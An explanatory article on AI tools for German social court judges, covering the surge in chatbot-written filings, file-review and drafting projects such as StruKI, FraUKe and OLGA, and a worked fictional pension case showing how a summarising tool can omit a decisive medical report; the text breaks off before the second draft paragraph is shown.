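# AI assistance for social court judges: case review, draft decisions, safeguards and accountability

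## What social courts decide and why their judges want help

AI assistance for social court judges is software that helps a judge read a case file or write a decision in a dispute over social benefits. A file-review assistant sorts, extracts and summarises the file's contents without proposing an outcome. A drafting assistant writes all or part of a decision for the judge to edit. Most current tools of both kinds use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text piece by piece. Public chatbots use the same technology, and people who sue over their benefits increasingly use them to write to the court.

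Germany has a separate branch of social courts (Sozialgerichte) for disputes between individuals and public bodies or insurers over pensions, unemployment and basic income benefits, health and care insurance, and disability. A case may arise when a jobcentre, the local office that pays basic income support to people who are able to work, cuts a payment because someone missed an appointment, or when a health insurer refuses a particular wheelchair. It may also arise when a pension insurer denies a disability pension to a man with a damaged back because it finds that he can still work six hours a day. Some disputes are small and unusual. *The Court*, a description by the Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht) of its own work, lists rulings that health insurance need not supply an older man with a wig and that the education allowance for poor families does not cover the rent of a school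 cello.

Before suing, a person normally has to file an objection (Widerspruch), which obliges the authority to review its decision. If the authority upholds the decision, the person can take the case to court.

Germany's social courts have three levels. A lawsuit starts at a local social court, and the losing side can often appeal to the state's Higher Social Court, which examines the facts and law afresh. The Federal Social Court in Kassel rules only on points of law. It hears no witnesses and must accept the facts as the Higher Social Court found them. The Federal Social Court says it is basically unimportant at that stage whether the judges below misread a medical report, or took something from the file that it did not contain in that form, unless a party can show a procedural error and raise it properly. A factual mistake that isn't found at the first two levels will therefore usually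 stand.

At first instance, one professional judge sits with two lay judges, citizens without legal training who have an equal vote and can together outvote the professional. The Bundessozialgericht says lay judges are there partly to anchor these courts in civil society and partly because of the kind of facts at issue, such as accidents at work.

Social courts are deliberately easy to access. Insured people, benefit recipients and disabled people pay no court fees, and if they lose, they do not have to cover the authority's costs. Nobody needs a lawyer at the first two levels, and a claimant can send the court a handwritten page saying that the jobcentre made a mistake.

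The duty to investigate (Amtsermittlung) makes this workable. In an ordinary civil case, the judge decides on the facts the parties bring. Under the Social Courts Act, which governs procedure, the social court has to establish the facts itself, and the parties' submissions and requests for evidence do not limit what it may look into. In practice, the judge sends for the authority's file, asks the claimant's doctors for reports, commissions a medical expert if the reports conflict, and presses the claimant to supply whatever is missing. The judge also has to help an unrepresented person put the claim in a form the court can rule on. These duties protect people who write badly or know no law, but they also mean that a judge cannot set aside a long, confused submission, because it may contain the fact that decides the case.

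### Judgment, Gerichtsbescheid and interim order

By default, a contested lawsuit ends with a judgment after an oral hearing. The parties appear before the full bench, the judge sets out the case, the claimant can speak, and the three judges deliberate and vote. If both sides agree, the court can skip the hearing, but the lay judges still take part in the judgment.

A Gerichtsbescheid is a written decision that the professional judge makes without a hearing or lay judges. The law allows it only if the case poses no particular difficulty of fact or law and the facts are clear. The judge must first tell the parties and let them comment, but they cannot veto the procedure. The decision has the same effect as a judgment, and the losing party can appeal against it in the same way. If there is no right of appeal, either party can insist on a hearing instead.

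Interim proceedings serve people who cannot wait for the outcome of an objection or a lawsuit. betanet, a German guide to social law, gives the example of a Mr Ylmaz, whose jobcentre refuses his application for basic income support and then rejects his objection. He sues and at the same time asks the social court for a provisional order. The court orders the jobcentre to pay him until the lawsuit is decided. To get such an order, he must show that the matter is urgent and that he will probably win the main case. He only has to make both points credible, which is a lower standard than proof. The court can also suspend a benefit cut that has already taken effect. If he later loses the lawsuit, the jobcentre can ask for its money back.

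A professional judge normally makes orders of this kind alone, from the written submissions, within days or weeks. These orders take priority, and the hours spent on them leave less time for other lawsuits. It therefore matters a good deal which type of case is growing.

### The caseload

The steepest increases concern jobcentres. In 2025 people filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions. From January to July 2026, objections rose by 31 percent compared with the same months of 2025, lawsuits by about 19 percent and interim proceedings by 125 percent. Interim proceedings increased in all sixteen states and more than doubled in twelve. These figures come from a joint press release by three organisations on the claimants' side: Tacheles, an association of unemployed people and welfare recipients; Sanktionsfrei, which among other things replaces money that jobcentres have withheld;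 and RAV, an association of lawyers. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) quotes the release at length and links it to Gwendolyn Stilling's expert report on the obstacles people face in enforcing social rights.

Main proceedings at Germany's social courts had already grown by 10 percent in 2025, and interim proceedings by 47 percent, according to a survey by the judges' journal *Deutsche Richterzeitung* cited in the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (November 2026). In North Rhine-Westphalia, interim proceedings rose by 55 percent that year, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, a German judges' association. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (July 2026) reported an increase of almost 60 percent in Baden-Württemberg and quoted the president of the state's Higher Social Court, Bernd Mutschler,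 as saying that nobody had seen such high numbers for years. Hamburg had more than twice as many interim proceedings as the year before, according to n-tv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026). In Lower Saxony, n-tv's *KI führt zu deutlich mehr Klagen bei Sozialgerichten* (2026) attributed a marked rise in lawsuits to AI.

These percentages are only roughly comparable because the joint release covers disputes with jobcentres, while the state figures appear to cover the courts' work more broadly, and the periods differ. The direction of change is the same, however, and wherever a source gives both numbers, urgent applications have grown much faster than ordinary lawsuits.

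### Chatbots, benefit cuts and faulty decisions

Judges complain first about the length of filings. Urgent applications now often run to 20 pages or more, according to the Walsroder Zeitung. Saxony's justice minister spoke of statements of claim of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht*. The Lausitzer Rundschau's *Justiz in Brandenburg* reports a case with 800 pages of AI material, though it covers Brandenburg's courts in general.

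The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung gives the most specific account of problems with the content of these submissions. A chatbot asked for an urgent application often fails to mention that a person must have properly registered as unemployed to receive unemployment benefit. Or it recommends going to court before the person has applied to the jobcentre, when there is no decision to dispute yet. Claimants forward the text unchecked, so parts of it are irrelevant, wrong or hallucinated (presented as fact without any basis in the model's sources). The court still has to examine these submissions carefully. Some claimants also stop responding to the judge's questions and requests for documents because they leave the whole exchange to the chatbot. The association does see a good use for chatbots in helping people with language difficulties describe their situation.

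Nobody knows how much of the increase comes from chatbots, because the courts do not count AI-written filings. In a survey of several social courts by the news network RND, carried in the Walsroder Zeitung, judges from Hannover to Dresden reported that such filings were becoming more common, but their impressions cannot show what share of the increase is due to AI. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung attributes the rise to AI "in part", and n-tv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (2026), on Bavaria, calls AI one of several reasons.

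Interim proceedings have grown much faster than lawsuits. Chatbots could explain this if they steer people towards urgent applications whether or not these make sense, but harsher benefit cuts could produce a similar pattern. Someone whose jobcentre stops all payments needs an interim order at once, while the lawsuit follows only after the authority has dealt with the objection, often months later.

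Cuts seem to play a part. junge Welt reported that the number of people whose standard benefit was reduced rose by a quarter from the year before. In November 2025, Tacheles (2025) described a bill that would make the rules stricter. A second missed appointment would cost 30 percent of the standard benefit for a month (168.90 euros), and a third would cost all of it. Anyone who then failed to contact the jobcentre within a month would count as unreachable and receive nothing, and a single person would lose the rent payment too. Stilling's report likewise gives growing material pressure on people with low incomes as a possible explanation for the urgent cases.

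These rules were still a bill in November 2025, so they cannot explain why interim proceedings grew by 47 percent that year. Tougher practice under the older rules might explain some of the growth. But lawsuits can also surge without chatbots, as they did in the social courts in the years after the 2005 reform that created the jobcentres. Chatbots probably account for a good part of the growth in urgent applications, and benefit cuts probably added to it in 2026, though any percentage would be a guess.

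Faulty decisions also cause lawsuits. About one in three lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. Of the successful objections, 51 percent succeeded because of an error or omission by the authority. The welfare groups behind the joint release, which Sell also quotes for these figures, take them as proof that people have good reason to challenge decisions. That seems right, but it would explain the increase in cases only if jobcentres now make more mistakes than they used to, and figures for a single year cannot show that. The 2025 figures also do not show how the additional cases of 2026 will end, or how often urgent applications written by a chatbot succeed.

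In an interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court, Christine Fuchsloch, warned that the mass of AI-assisted urgent applications could block the justice system. The headline describes them as filings that lead to nothing. Welfare groups focus on the people who file. Harald Thomé of Tacheles points out that the state pays a lawyer 42 euros for advising a poor client and 102 euros for representing that client in an objection, which can mean working through hundreds of pages. The usual fee for an urgent case without a hearing is about 515 euros including tax. The number of specialist lawyers in social law has been falling for years. Under those conditions, a free chatbot may be the only help a claimant can find at short notice.

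So the two sides disagree less than it sounds. A chatbot can help people bring hopeless applications to court, but also justified ones that they would otherwise not have filed. Both kinds may have the same length and confident tone, so a judge has to spend time telling them apart.

### The judges' call for tools of their own

Several remedies are under discussion. Jens Blüggel, president of the Higher Social Court of North Rhine-Westphalia, wants simple applications and more dialogue, according to n-tv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026). The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposes a digital form that guides people through an application. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for lawsuits, as Die Sachsen News reported, and the debate in Brandenburg includes fines. A fee would reduce the number of hopeless cases, but the third of claimants who turn out to be at least partly right would also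 have to pay it, and most of them have very little money.

Judges' associations have increasingly asked for better technology. Richterbund Hessen's *HeMi 2/2026* (2026), the magazine of the judges' association in Hesse, had AI lawsuits in the social courts as its cover topic. In the same month the national association warned of a wave of AI-generated lawsuits. According to Express' *„Die Ungeduld wächst“: Richterbund schlägt Alarm*, the association said that law firms have long used AI, the courts lag behind, and judges want help quickly.

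The most direct demand came from the judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt, which wants judges to be allowed to use professional AI so that they can keep up with AI-generated filings. The Mitteldeutsche Zeitung's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* reported this on 28 November 2026. The association's chairman, Christian Löffler, told the paper that AI-generated filings of hundreds of pages must not be allowed to paralyse the courts, and said, "We need equality of arms." Christina Apitz, a spokeswoman for the social court in Halle, confirmed that AI-generated filings had clearly increased. Hiring will not quickly relieve the pressure, since the state has to recruit up to 390 judges for all its courts by 2033 (Reeßing 2026, *Richtereinstellungen*).

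Löffler's phrase "equality of arms" is slightly inaccurate, because the principle applies to the two parties to a case, and a judge with a duty to investigate is not the claimant's opponent. Such a judge needs software that helps find the few pages that matter among several hundred, which is roughly what a file-review project at the social court in Ulm set out to provide. A tool that also drafts the decision would be a much larger step.

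## How a file-review assistant turns a case file into an overview

The project in Ulm started in 2024 as AKIRA, which stands for general AI assistance for judges. Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry ran it with the companies Materna and Infora, the German language model developer Aleph Alpha, and GovTech Campus Deutschland, an association that brings public bodies and technology firms together. Judges from the Social Court of Ulm contributed their knowledge of the cases. According to Materna's *Digital judicial assistants* (2024), the partners wanted to find out how far a large language model could organise extensive court files. The ministry eventually hoped to have an assistant that every court could use.

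Social courts are an obvious place to try a file-review assistant. The authority's file comes to the court with the lawsuit, and the judge, who has a duty to investigate, must find the relevant facts in it. Such files often run to several thousand pages, according to the Deutscher Sozialgerichtstag's *Wir gestalten das Verfahren von morgen*, the programme of a 2025 workshop on AI in social court cases. Materna's project manager, Tobias Pelster, said the structure of the documents varies, sometimes considerably, with the authority that produced them.

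### From AKIRA to StruKI

AKIRA became one half of a larger project called StruKI (Strukturierung mit KI, "structuring with AI"). In April 2025 the justice ministry described the project's two parallel feasibility studies in an answer to two members of the state parliament (Karrais and Weinmann, 2025, *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg*). In one, Materna worked with the judges in Ulm. In the other, the software company Codefy worked with judges at the Regional Court of Karlsruhe, which hears civil and criminal cases. Each study had to establish whether a comprehensive assistant was technically possible, describe what the state would need to buy, and produce a prototype for evaluation. Codefy could draw on ASTRA, an earlier project at the Regional Court of Hechingen. The ministry had merged ASTRA into StruKI in autumn 2024 to avoid paying for the same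 development twice.

The federal government provided 20 million euros for AI projects led by Baden-Württemberg. Of this, 11 million went to a national AI strategy and a shared technical platform for the courts, and 9 million to StruKI and related applications. The 9 million covers expenses until the end of 2026. It also pays for software that anonymises judgments and for a project office, so StruKI alone costs less.

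In April 2025 the ministry expected both studies to finish by mid-2025 and a first application with limited functions to be ready by early 2026. In February 2026 it told another member of parliament, Weirauch (2026), in *Digitalisierung in der baden-württembergischen Justiz*, that StruKI was still developing the assistant. The April 2026 register of court technology projects by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) lists both studies as completed. Its StruKI entry describes the project as continuing, with additional uses, but its summary table lists only "continuation planned".

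Searches have found no results from the two studies, including error rates, time saved, or how well the prototypes handled real files. They have also found no news of the project's status after April 2026, so it is unclear whether any judge was using StruKI at the end of the year. The state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, reported in *Informationstechnik und Digitalisierung in der Justiz* (2026) that the courts were using their first AI applications, but it did not name StruKI, and the state had other AI tools by then.

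StruKI may be a hard project. The ministry wrote in 2025 that specialised applications had served it better than general-purpose systems because they need less training data, give more accurate results and hallucinate less. An assistant for every kind of court file is among the most general kinds of court software. But the advantage of specialised software may be shrinking. In 2024 the ministry replaced parts of its anonymisation tool with generative AI because language models had advanced so quickly.

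Some of the benefit may not require generative AI. Bavaria introduced Codefy's software across its courts at the end of 2024. According to the presidents of the higher regional courts, Bavaria uses it without AI functions, while individual practitioners test a version with generative AI. Hesse finished a pilot of Codefy and has no current plans to use it in practice, though the register does not include a reason.

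### A pension file of 1,200 pages

The ministry's answers describe what StruKI should deliver but not how it works. The steps below are common in similar tools, and an invented case shows what they do to a file.

Ms Keller, a fictional 57-year-old claimant, packed goods in a warehouse until March 2022, when back pain and depression made her stop. She has lived on her husband's income since then and has paid no further pension contributions. In April 2023 she applied for a reduced-earning-capacity pension (Erwerbsminderungsrente). She sued after the pension insurer rejected her application.

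Her pension depends on how many hours a day she can work under normal conditions in any job, not only in a warehouse. If she can work less than three hours, she gets a full pension. If she can work at least three but less than six, she gets half a pension, or a full one if she has no part-time job and the labour market is closed to her. If she can work six hours or more, she gets no pension.

She must also have paid compulsory contributions for three of the five years before her capacity fell. Since she stopped paying in March 2022, and nothing else in her record extends the period, she qualifies only if her capacity fell by about the end of March 2024.

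The file contains four assessments of how many hours she can work. The insurer's doctor examined her once, in June 2023, and found that she could work six hours or more. In a one-page letter in November 2023, her psychiatrist said she could work under three hours. A rehabilitation clinic, where she spent five weeks in January and February 2024, found that she could work three to under six hours. The court's expert found the same range in May 2025 but could not say whether it had already applied before the examination.

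The clinic's report is therefore decisive. It is the only detailed evidence that Ms Keller was already unable to work six hours a day before the deadline. The insurer's refusal does not mention it, because the clinic had sent it to the rehabilitation department, not the pensions department. The court received it on page 655 of the file.

### From scanned pages to separate documents

The process starts with page images. All courts in Baden-Württemberg have had electronic files since December 2025, and lawyers must send their documents electronically. People without a lawyer may still write on paper, as the ministry told Weirauch, and the court then scans their letters. Social courts get many such letters because they don't require people to have a lawyer.

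Text recognition turns each image into text and records where the words are on the page. It works well on clean print and less well on handwriting, old faxes and stamps that cover a line. A less obvious problem is that it can miss ticks on forms. The clinic recorded Ms Keller's capacity by ticking one of three boxes: six hours or more, three to under six, or under three. If the software picks up the printed words but not the tick, the text contains all three answers and doesn't show which one the clinic chose. Newer models that process the image directly read ticks and handwriting better, but where the original is illegible they may insert a plausible word, which is harder for the judge to notice than garbled letters.

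The software then has to divide this text into documents. An insurer's file may arrive as a few very long PDFs, in which a medical report, a fax cover sheet and an internal note follow each other without a break. The software should produce a table of contents with the type, author, date and first and last page of each document. Typical mistakes are attaching the last page of a report to the following letter, or taking the date on the receipt stamp for the document's date. The Regional Court of Kaiserslautern has completed a pilot of software that sorts documents into categories and names them.

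Copies cause more trouble. Doctors send a report to the insurer, the insurer sends it to the court, and the claimant encloses it again with her lawsuit. Hiding the copies can save hours of reading. But Ms Keller's clinic wrote a two-page discharge letter on her last day and a full 14-page report two weeks later. They share a letterhead, patient, dates and diagnoses. Only the full report has the boxes for working hours. A program that compares documents loosely will keep the letter and hide the report.

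### Extracting facts and putting them in order

The software extracts the dates, diagnoses, benefits and requests from each document. If it uses a language model, it usually gives the model the text and requests the answers in fixed fields, with the page for each. The result is a set of short records, such as "recurrent depression, clinic, February 2024, page 604".

Each record needs to preserve who said something and how sure they were. If a doctor writes that a patient reports being able to sit for only twenty minutes, the record should attribute this to the patient, because the doctor has not measured it. German doctors put "V. a." before a diagnosis they suspect, and leaving out those letters makes a suspected illness look confirmed. Requests can also change. Ms Keller first asked for a full pension and, after the expert's report, for at least half of one. An overview that shows only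 her first request misstates what she now wants from the court.

Undated findings are especially risky in her case. Her file contains a spinal scan that is missing its first page, which showed the date. If the software uses the upload date instead, a finding from before the March 2024 deadline can appear to date from after it. The software should leave the date field empty and show a warning.

Sorting the records by date produces a timeline. A table of disputed points, with the two sides' accounts next to each other, is harder to produce because the software has to match statements about the same question across many documents. Civil judges call this table a Relationstabelle. Regional courts in Munich and Kiel are testing software that creates one automatically.

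A social court can't rely on that method alone, because it must also investigate points the parties don't raise. The insurer refused Ms Keller's pension because of her working hours, so neither side mentioned the contribution deadline. A table compiled only from their letters would leave out that deadline, which decides the case. The software also needs a list of the legal conditions for this pension and has to check the file against each one.

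The table should list contradictory medical opinions next to each other, with the date and basis of each. A weaker system will choose the most recent opinion, or combine them into a statement that most doctors consider Ms Keller's capacity limited. That statement is true, but it doesn't show whether they consider her capacity limited enough for a full pension or only half of one.

### The summary and its source links

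At this point a language model writes a few pages. It can work from the extracted records, the original pages or both. The records are short and easy to check, but they lack anything that an earlier step lost. The original pages still contain that information, and some models can take in a file of 1,200 pages at once. Even so, a model may leave out a decisive page or add something that isn't in the file. To measure how often either happens, someone has to know beforehand what a correct summary of the file would contain.

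Source links connect statements in the summary to pages of the file. The safer method is to record the page number when the system extracts the information. Some systems instead write the text first and then search for a page that resembles each sentence. This can produce a link to a page that covers the right subject but doesn't support the statement, such as a letter announcing the clinic's report instead of the report itself. A good link lets the judge detect a hallucination in seconds, but links don't reveal information that the summary omits.

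### Two overviews of the same file

A good overview of the medical evidence on Ms Keller could look like this:

| Assessment | Hours a day | Basis | Since when | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's doctor, June 2023 | Six or more | One examination | Not applicable | 212 |
| Treating psychiatrist, November 2023 | Under three | Ongoing treatment, no test results | Not stated | 391 |
| Rehabilitation clinic, February 2024 | Three to under six | Five weeks of inpatient observation | At the latest since admission in January 2024 | 656 |
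| Court's expert, May 2025 | Three to under six | Examination and file | Certain only from May 2025 | 1,131 |

Below the table, the overview would list three open points. Ms Keller's contributions cover her only if her capacity fell by about the end of March 2024. The insurer's decision does not discuss the clinic's report. The scan of her spine has no date. A judge who reads the overview would know which pages to open first, but it would not suggest who should win.

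In the faulty version, the third row is missing because the software mistook the clinic's report for a copy of the discharge letter and hid it. The timeline still shows the five weeks in the clinic, with the correct diagnoses and a link to the letter on page 604. The summary states that the insurer's doctor found six hours or more, that the psychiatrist disagreed without giving test results, and that the court's expert is certain of a reduced capacity only from May 2025. Every sentence is true and every link opens the right page. A judge who relied on this version would probably conclude that nobody had shown a reduced capacity before the deadline, and dismiss the lawsuit.

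Ms Keller could appeal, but if the judges at the Higher Social Court worked from the same overview, they could repeat the mistake, and it would then usually stand.

A complete list of the documents, including those the software has hidden and its reason for hiding them, would help a judge find relevant documents that the summary has left out. In a pension case, the judge could then go through everything that came from a doctor or a clinic. That takes some time, but far less than reading 1,200 pages. Checking each sentence of the summary against its source links would not reveal these omissions.

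### An assistant for medical assessors

A project for doctors in the same state has published more about its design. Baden-Württemberg's social affairs ministry commissioned the Munich company calliora to build an assistant for doctors in public health offices. These doctors assess, for example, whether a civil servant is fit for duty, whether the state should help pay for a treatment, or whether a mentally ill person meets the conditions for compulsory measures. An assessment typically takes several hours, much of it spent reading and comparing findings. This makes the work similar to a social judge's, except that the doctor can also examine the person.

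The 2026 calliora white paper *Proof-of-Concept (POC): KI im Begutachtungswesen* divides the process into four steps: processing the documents, writing a structured summary, providing the relevant rules, and producing the assessment. After each step the doctor can correct or reject the result, and the next step uses the corrected version. The original documents remain available throughout. In Ms Keller's file, a judge who noticed the hidden report at the first step would then have it in the table and the summary as well. If the assistant produced only a finished summary, the judge would have to find the mistake in the text and then work out what else it had affected.

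At the doctors' request, the summary shows contradictory findings side by side. It also marks patients' own statements as subjective and gives priority to objective tests and to the findings of official doctors. A social court should not copy the priority for official doctors. In a pension case, one of the assessments usually comes from a doctor working for or on behalf of the defendant, and ranking it above the treating psychiatrist's would favour one party before the judge has weighed any evidence. The more a tool evaluates evidence in this way, the harder it becomes to argue that it falls outside the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act.

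The doctors also rejected the part of the original plan in which the system would propose its own assessment. They wanted to decide for themselves, so the software now requires their decision before it generates the text of the assessment. It then writes the reasons for that decision and resolves contradictions between the findings in line with it. This makes it harder for a doctor to simply accept the software's assessment, but generating reasons for whatever result the doctor enters could make a poor decision look well founded. Conflicting findings that were clear in the summary may also become less noticeable in the final text. A file-review assistant for a court would stop before this stage. In 2025 the justice ministry told Karrais and Weinmann that it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions.

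The trial provides limited evidence. Users found the structured summary especially useful, and a second assessment office, which had not helped develop the system, reported that it already saved noticeable time. The white paper gives no error rates or measured time savings. The developers used only synthetic files, written with doctors from the health office in Reutlingen. This protected patients' data, but synthetic files include problems such as half-legible faxes or almost identical clinic reports only if someone deliberately adds them.

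## How a draft decision is produced

After reviewing the file, the judge must decide the case and explain the decision in writing. A German judgment opens with an operative part (Tenor), which might dismiss the lawsuit or order the pension insurer to pay, followed by the facts and the reasons. A drafting assistant can produce these parts in three ways. It can assemble text blocks that judges have approved. It can have a language model write from statutes, earlier judgments and pages of the file. Or it can use fixed rules for the calculations and the model only for the prose.

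In any of these designs, the outcome can come from either the judge or the software. The judge can enter it before the software writes anything, so that the draft explains a decision already made. If the judge asks for a draft without entering an outcome, the software may produce one that grants or dismisses the claim, which is a proposed decision even if the court calls it something else.

### Assembling a judgment from text blocks

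Courts used text blocks long before language models. In North Rhine-Westphalia, judges write judgment templates in a program called TSJ, with placeholders such as "[departure date]". Two judges, Schlicht and Heetkamp (2023), told the state's parliament in *Digitalisierungsprozesse* that the program prompts the user for each item once and inserts it wherever it belongs.

The local court in Frankfurt and IBM extended this idea with FraUKe (Frankfurt's electronic judgment configurator), a tool that reads case documents automatically and helps to write judgments on air-passenger claims. The IBM slides *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (Metz, 2024) describe four steps. The software extracts information about the case from the parties' submissions. It then suggests text blocks that fit this information and the operative part, and fills in the details. The judge can finalise the document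 after a few changes.

The operative part is one of the inputs, so the outcome is set before the text is drafted. Metz does not specify who enters it. If the judge does, FraUKe only helps to word a decision the judge has already made. If the software worked out the operative part from the delay and the distance, it would be proposing the outcome as well as the wording, even though judges had written every sentence in the draft.

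The AI in such a configurator does rather little. Schlicht, who had seen two live demonstrations, considered FraUKe a fairly simple building-block system that could do less than TSJ, except that it could also read data such as the flight number, date and distance. He and Heetkamp thought that North Rhine-Westphalia could easily add this function to its own software. One advantage of this simplicity is that the text blocks contain no invented judgments unless a judge has put them there. Mistakes come from a misread date, an unsuitable block or a block that nobody has updated.

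FraUKe never got far beyond this stage. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts list it as a completed project that produced a demonstrator in 2022. The same court is now piloting FRIDA, which uses fixed rules to help judges prepare documents in traffic-offence cases.

The local court in Erding, whose district includes Munich airport, is piloting software from Ocos Solutions that extracts data from the statement of claim and drafts judgments in air-passenger cases. In April 2026 the pilot covered selected types of these cases, and the local courts in Nuremberg and Memmingen were possible next users. The register's entry is too short to show whether the judge picks the outcome first, or whether a language model writes any of the text. The only data it lists come from the claim. An airline that blames a storm will normally do so in its reply, so either the judge must add that defence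 to the draft or the pilot avoids cases in which it matters.

### Flight delays and disabilities

Air-passenger claims are an obvious choice for these tools because there are so many of them. German courts received 125,000 in 2023, 80 percent more than the year before, and the local court in Cologne alone received about 37,300, according to a document of the North Rhine-Westphalia state parliament that cites a survey by the *Deutsche Richterzeitung*.

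Air passenger claims are unusually uniform. A passenger may be entitled to compensation if the flight is at least three hours late, as DigitalService's *Air passenger rights* explains. The 2004 EU regulation behind these claims sets fixed amounts of 250, 400 or 600 euros, depending mainly on the distance. The court often needs only the booking, the route, the length of the delay and its cause. Once a judge has decided whether a storm excuses the airline, the answer will usually be the same for everyone on board. Specialised lawyers file long submissions in such mass cases, but these consist only of text blocks, according to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz*. Software can therefore be trained to find the relevant details.

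Even a flight case can raise a question that extracted dates cannot answer. In *Wirksamkeit und Nichtigkeit der Abtretung eines Anspruchs auf Ausgleichszahlung wegen Flugannullierung* (2025), AG Erding considered whether a claim for a cancelled flight had validly passed to a legal services company. The court had to consider which country's rules apply to a company that works only online.

Disability cases usually raise such questions. German authorities express a disability as a degree from 20 to 100, in steps of ten, and a person with at least 50 counts as severely disabled. Someone may have a back condition that would justify a degree of 30 and a depression that would justify 20. The law does not allow the authority or the court to add the two figures, and instead requires them to assess how the conditions affect each other. The overall degree may be 30 or 40, depending on whether the depression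 makes the pain harder to bear, so two people with the same diagnoses can rightly receive different degrees.

In such a case, a template saves some typing by supplying the legal standard and the history of the proceedings, but it cannot supply the paragraph that decides the case, which is about this particular person's back and depression. The same applies to the reasons in Ms Keller's pension case.

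Some social court cases resemble flight delay claims. If a jobcentre applies the same faulty rent limit to hundreds of households, a judge can settle the legal question once and reuse the reasons in the other cases. A configurator for social courts would probably have to start with such cases.

### Sorting appeals into batches

OLGA, the assistant used at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, starts with the whole set of cases instead of a single judgment. In 2023 the court had more than 13,000 pending appeals from buyers of diesel cars with allegedly manipulated emissions, and four specialised panels to hear them. Grounds of appeal often exceeded 180 pages. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how the court dealt with these appeals.

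The judges first determined which facts matter, such as the type of engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer had recalled the car. They also defined groups of cases based on their own earlier rulings. OLGA extracts these facts from the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, and assigns the appeal to a group. The judge can open the passage where OLGA found each fact. If OLGA finds several engines for one car, or contradictory information on a recall, it may be unable to assign the case, and the judge then assigns it.

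A presiding judge can then filter the list and schedule a day of hearings for cases that involve the same engine, emissions standard and law firm. Besides sorting cases, OLGA works as a configurator when it inserts the purchase price, the date and the mileage into templates for appeals that a panel wants to reject without a hearing.

The judges decide in advance how to treat each group of appeals, and the software assigns each appeal to the group it appears to fit. Metz notes that this assignment is a recommendation the judge can correct. If the software misreads an engine type, it could put an appeal into a group with the wrong standard reasons, so the extracted facts need as much attention as the draft text.

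Buyers filed more than 28,000 appeals, and fewer than 5,000 remained by autumn 2025. Spoenle partly credits OLGA for this, which is plausible, but the Federal Court of Justice also clarified the law in June 2023. That alone would have made many appeals easier to decide, and there is no comparable court without OLGA to measure the effect against.

### A language model that writes from retrieved passages

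A language model can write the paragraph that no template contains. But a model that relies only on its training has no information about Ms Keller and may misstate the law. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by searching a collection for relevant passages and then having the model write from them.

The software cuts the statutes, the judgments and the case file into short passages. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings receive similar lists. It does the same with the judge's instruction. The software then compares the vector of the instruction, q, with the vector of each passage, d:

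similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A value close to 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the passage probably concerns the same subject as the search. A search for "unable to work six hours" can therefore find a report that uses the phrase "half-days at most" instead.

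This kind of search is less reliable where small differences matter. The software treats "under three hours" and "three to under six hours" as close in meaning, but they lead to different pensions. Many systems therefore add an ordinary keyword search and use another model to re-rank the results. The system then sends the highest-ranked passages, perhaps ten or twenty, to the language model with the instruction, and the model writes the draft. If each passage is labelled with its page or case number, the draft can include links to its sources.

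The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte describe retrieval-augmented generation as a way to answer questions only from a database or an organisation's documents, but the method does not guarantee this. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, although an instruction to use only the retrieved passages makes this less likely.

German courts have so far used the method mainly to find information. IBM's XERA lets users ask questions about long documents, as Metz shows. At the local court in Königs Wusterhausen, near Berlin's airport, the tool KAI combines a chatbot with a database of air-passenger rulings. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are adapting a language model for the courts, and Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria were planning in April 2026 to test Beck Noxtua, a legal publisher's product for research and help with cases. The register does not describe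 any of these as a tool for writing judgments, but that would be a small technical step, because a system that can answer a question from the file with page references can also write a paragraph of reasons.

### One paragraph for Ms Keller, written twice

Suppose that the judge in Ms Keller's case uses such a system for the decisive part of the reasons, on whether her capacity fell before the deadline in March 2024. The search returns six passages, shortened here:

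| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| Social Code, Book VI, section 43 | The pension requires three years of compulsory contributions in the five years before capacity fell |
| Earlier judgment | If the court cannot establish when capacity fell, the claimant bears the consequences |
| File, page 212 | Insurer's doctor, June 2023: six hours or more |
| File, page 391 | Psychiatrist, November 2023: under three hours, no test results |
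| File, page 656 | Clinic, February 2024: three to under six hours, at the latest since admission in January |
| File, page 1,131 | Court's expert, May 2025: three to under six hours, earlier start uncertain |

In the first version, the judge has weighed the evidence and gives the system this instruction:

> The court finds that Ms Keller has been able to work only three to under six hours a day since January 2024 at the latest. It follows the clinic's assessment because the staff observed her for five weeks. Write the paragraph of the reasons on this point. Use only the passages provided and give the page for each medical finding.

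The system writes:

> The court is convinced that the claimant has been able to work only three to under six hours a day since January 2024 at the latest. The rehabilitation clinic reached this conclusion after observing her for five weeks (page 656). The court's expert found the same capacity in May 2025 and did not rule out an earlier start (page 1,131). The insurer's doctor considered her able to work six hours or more (page 212), but examined her seven months before she entered the clinic.

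In the second version, the judge leaves the outcome open:

> Write the paragraph of the reasons on when Ms Keller's working capacity fell below six hours a day. Use only the passages provided and give the page for each medical finding.

From the same six passages, the system writes:

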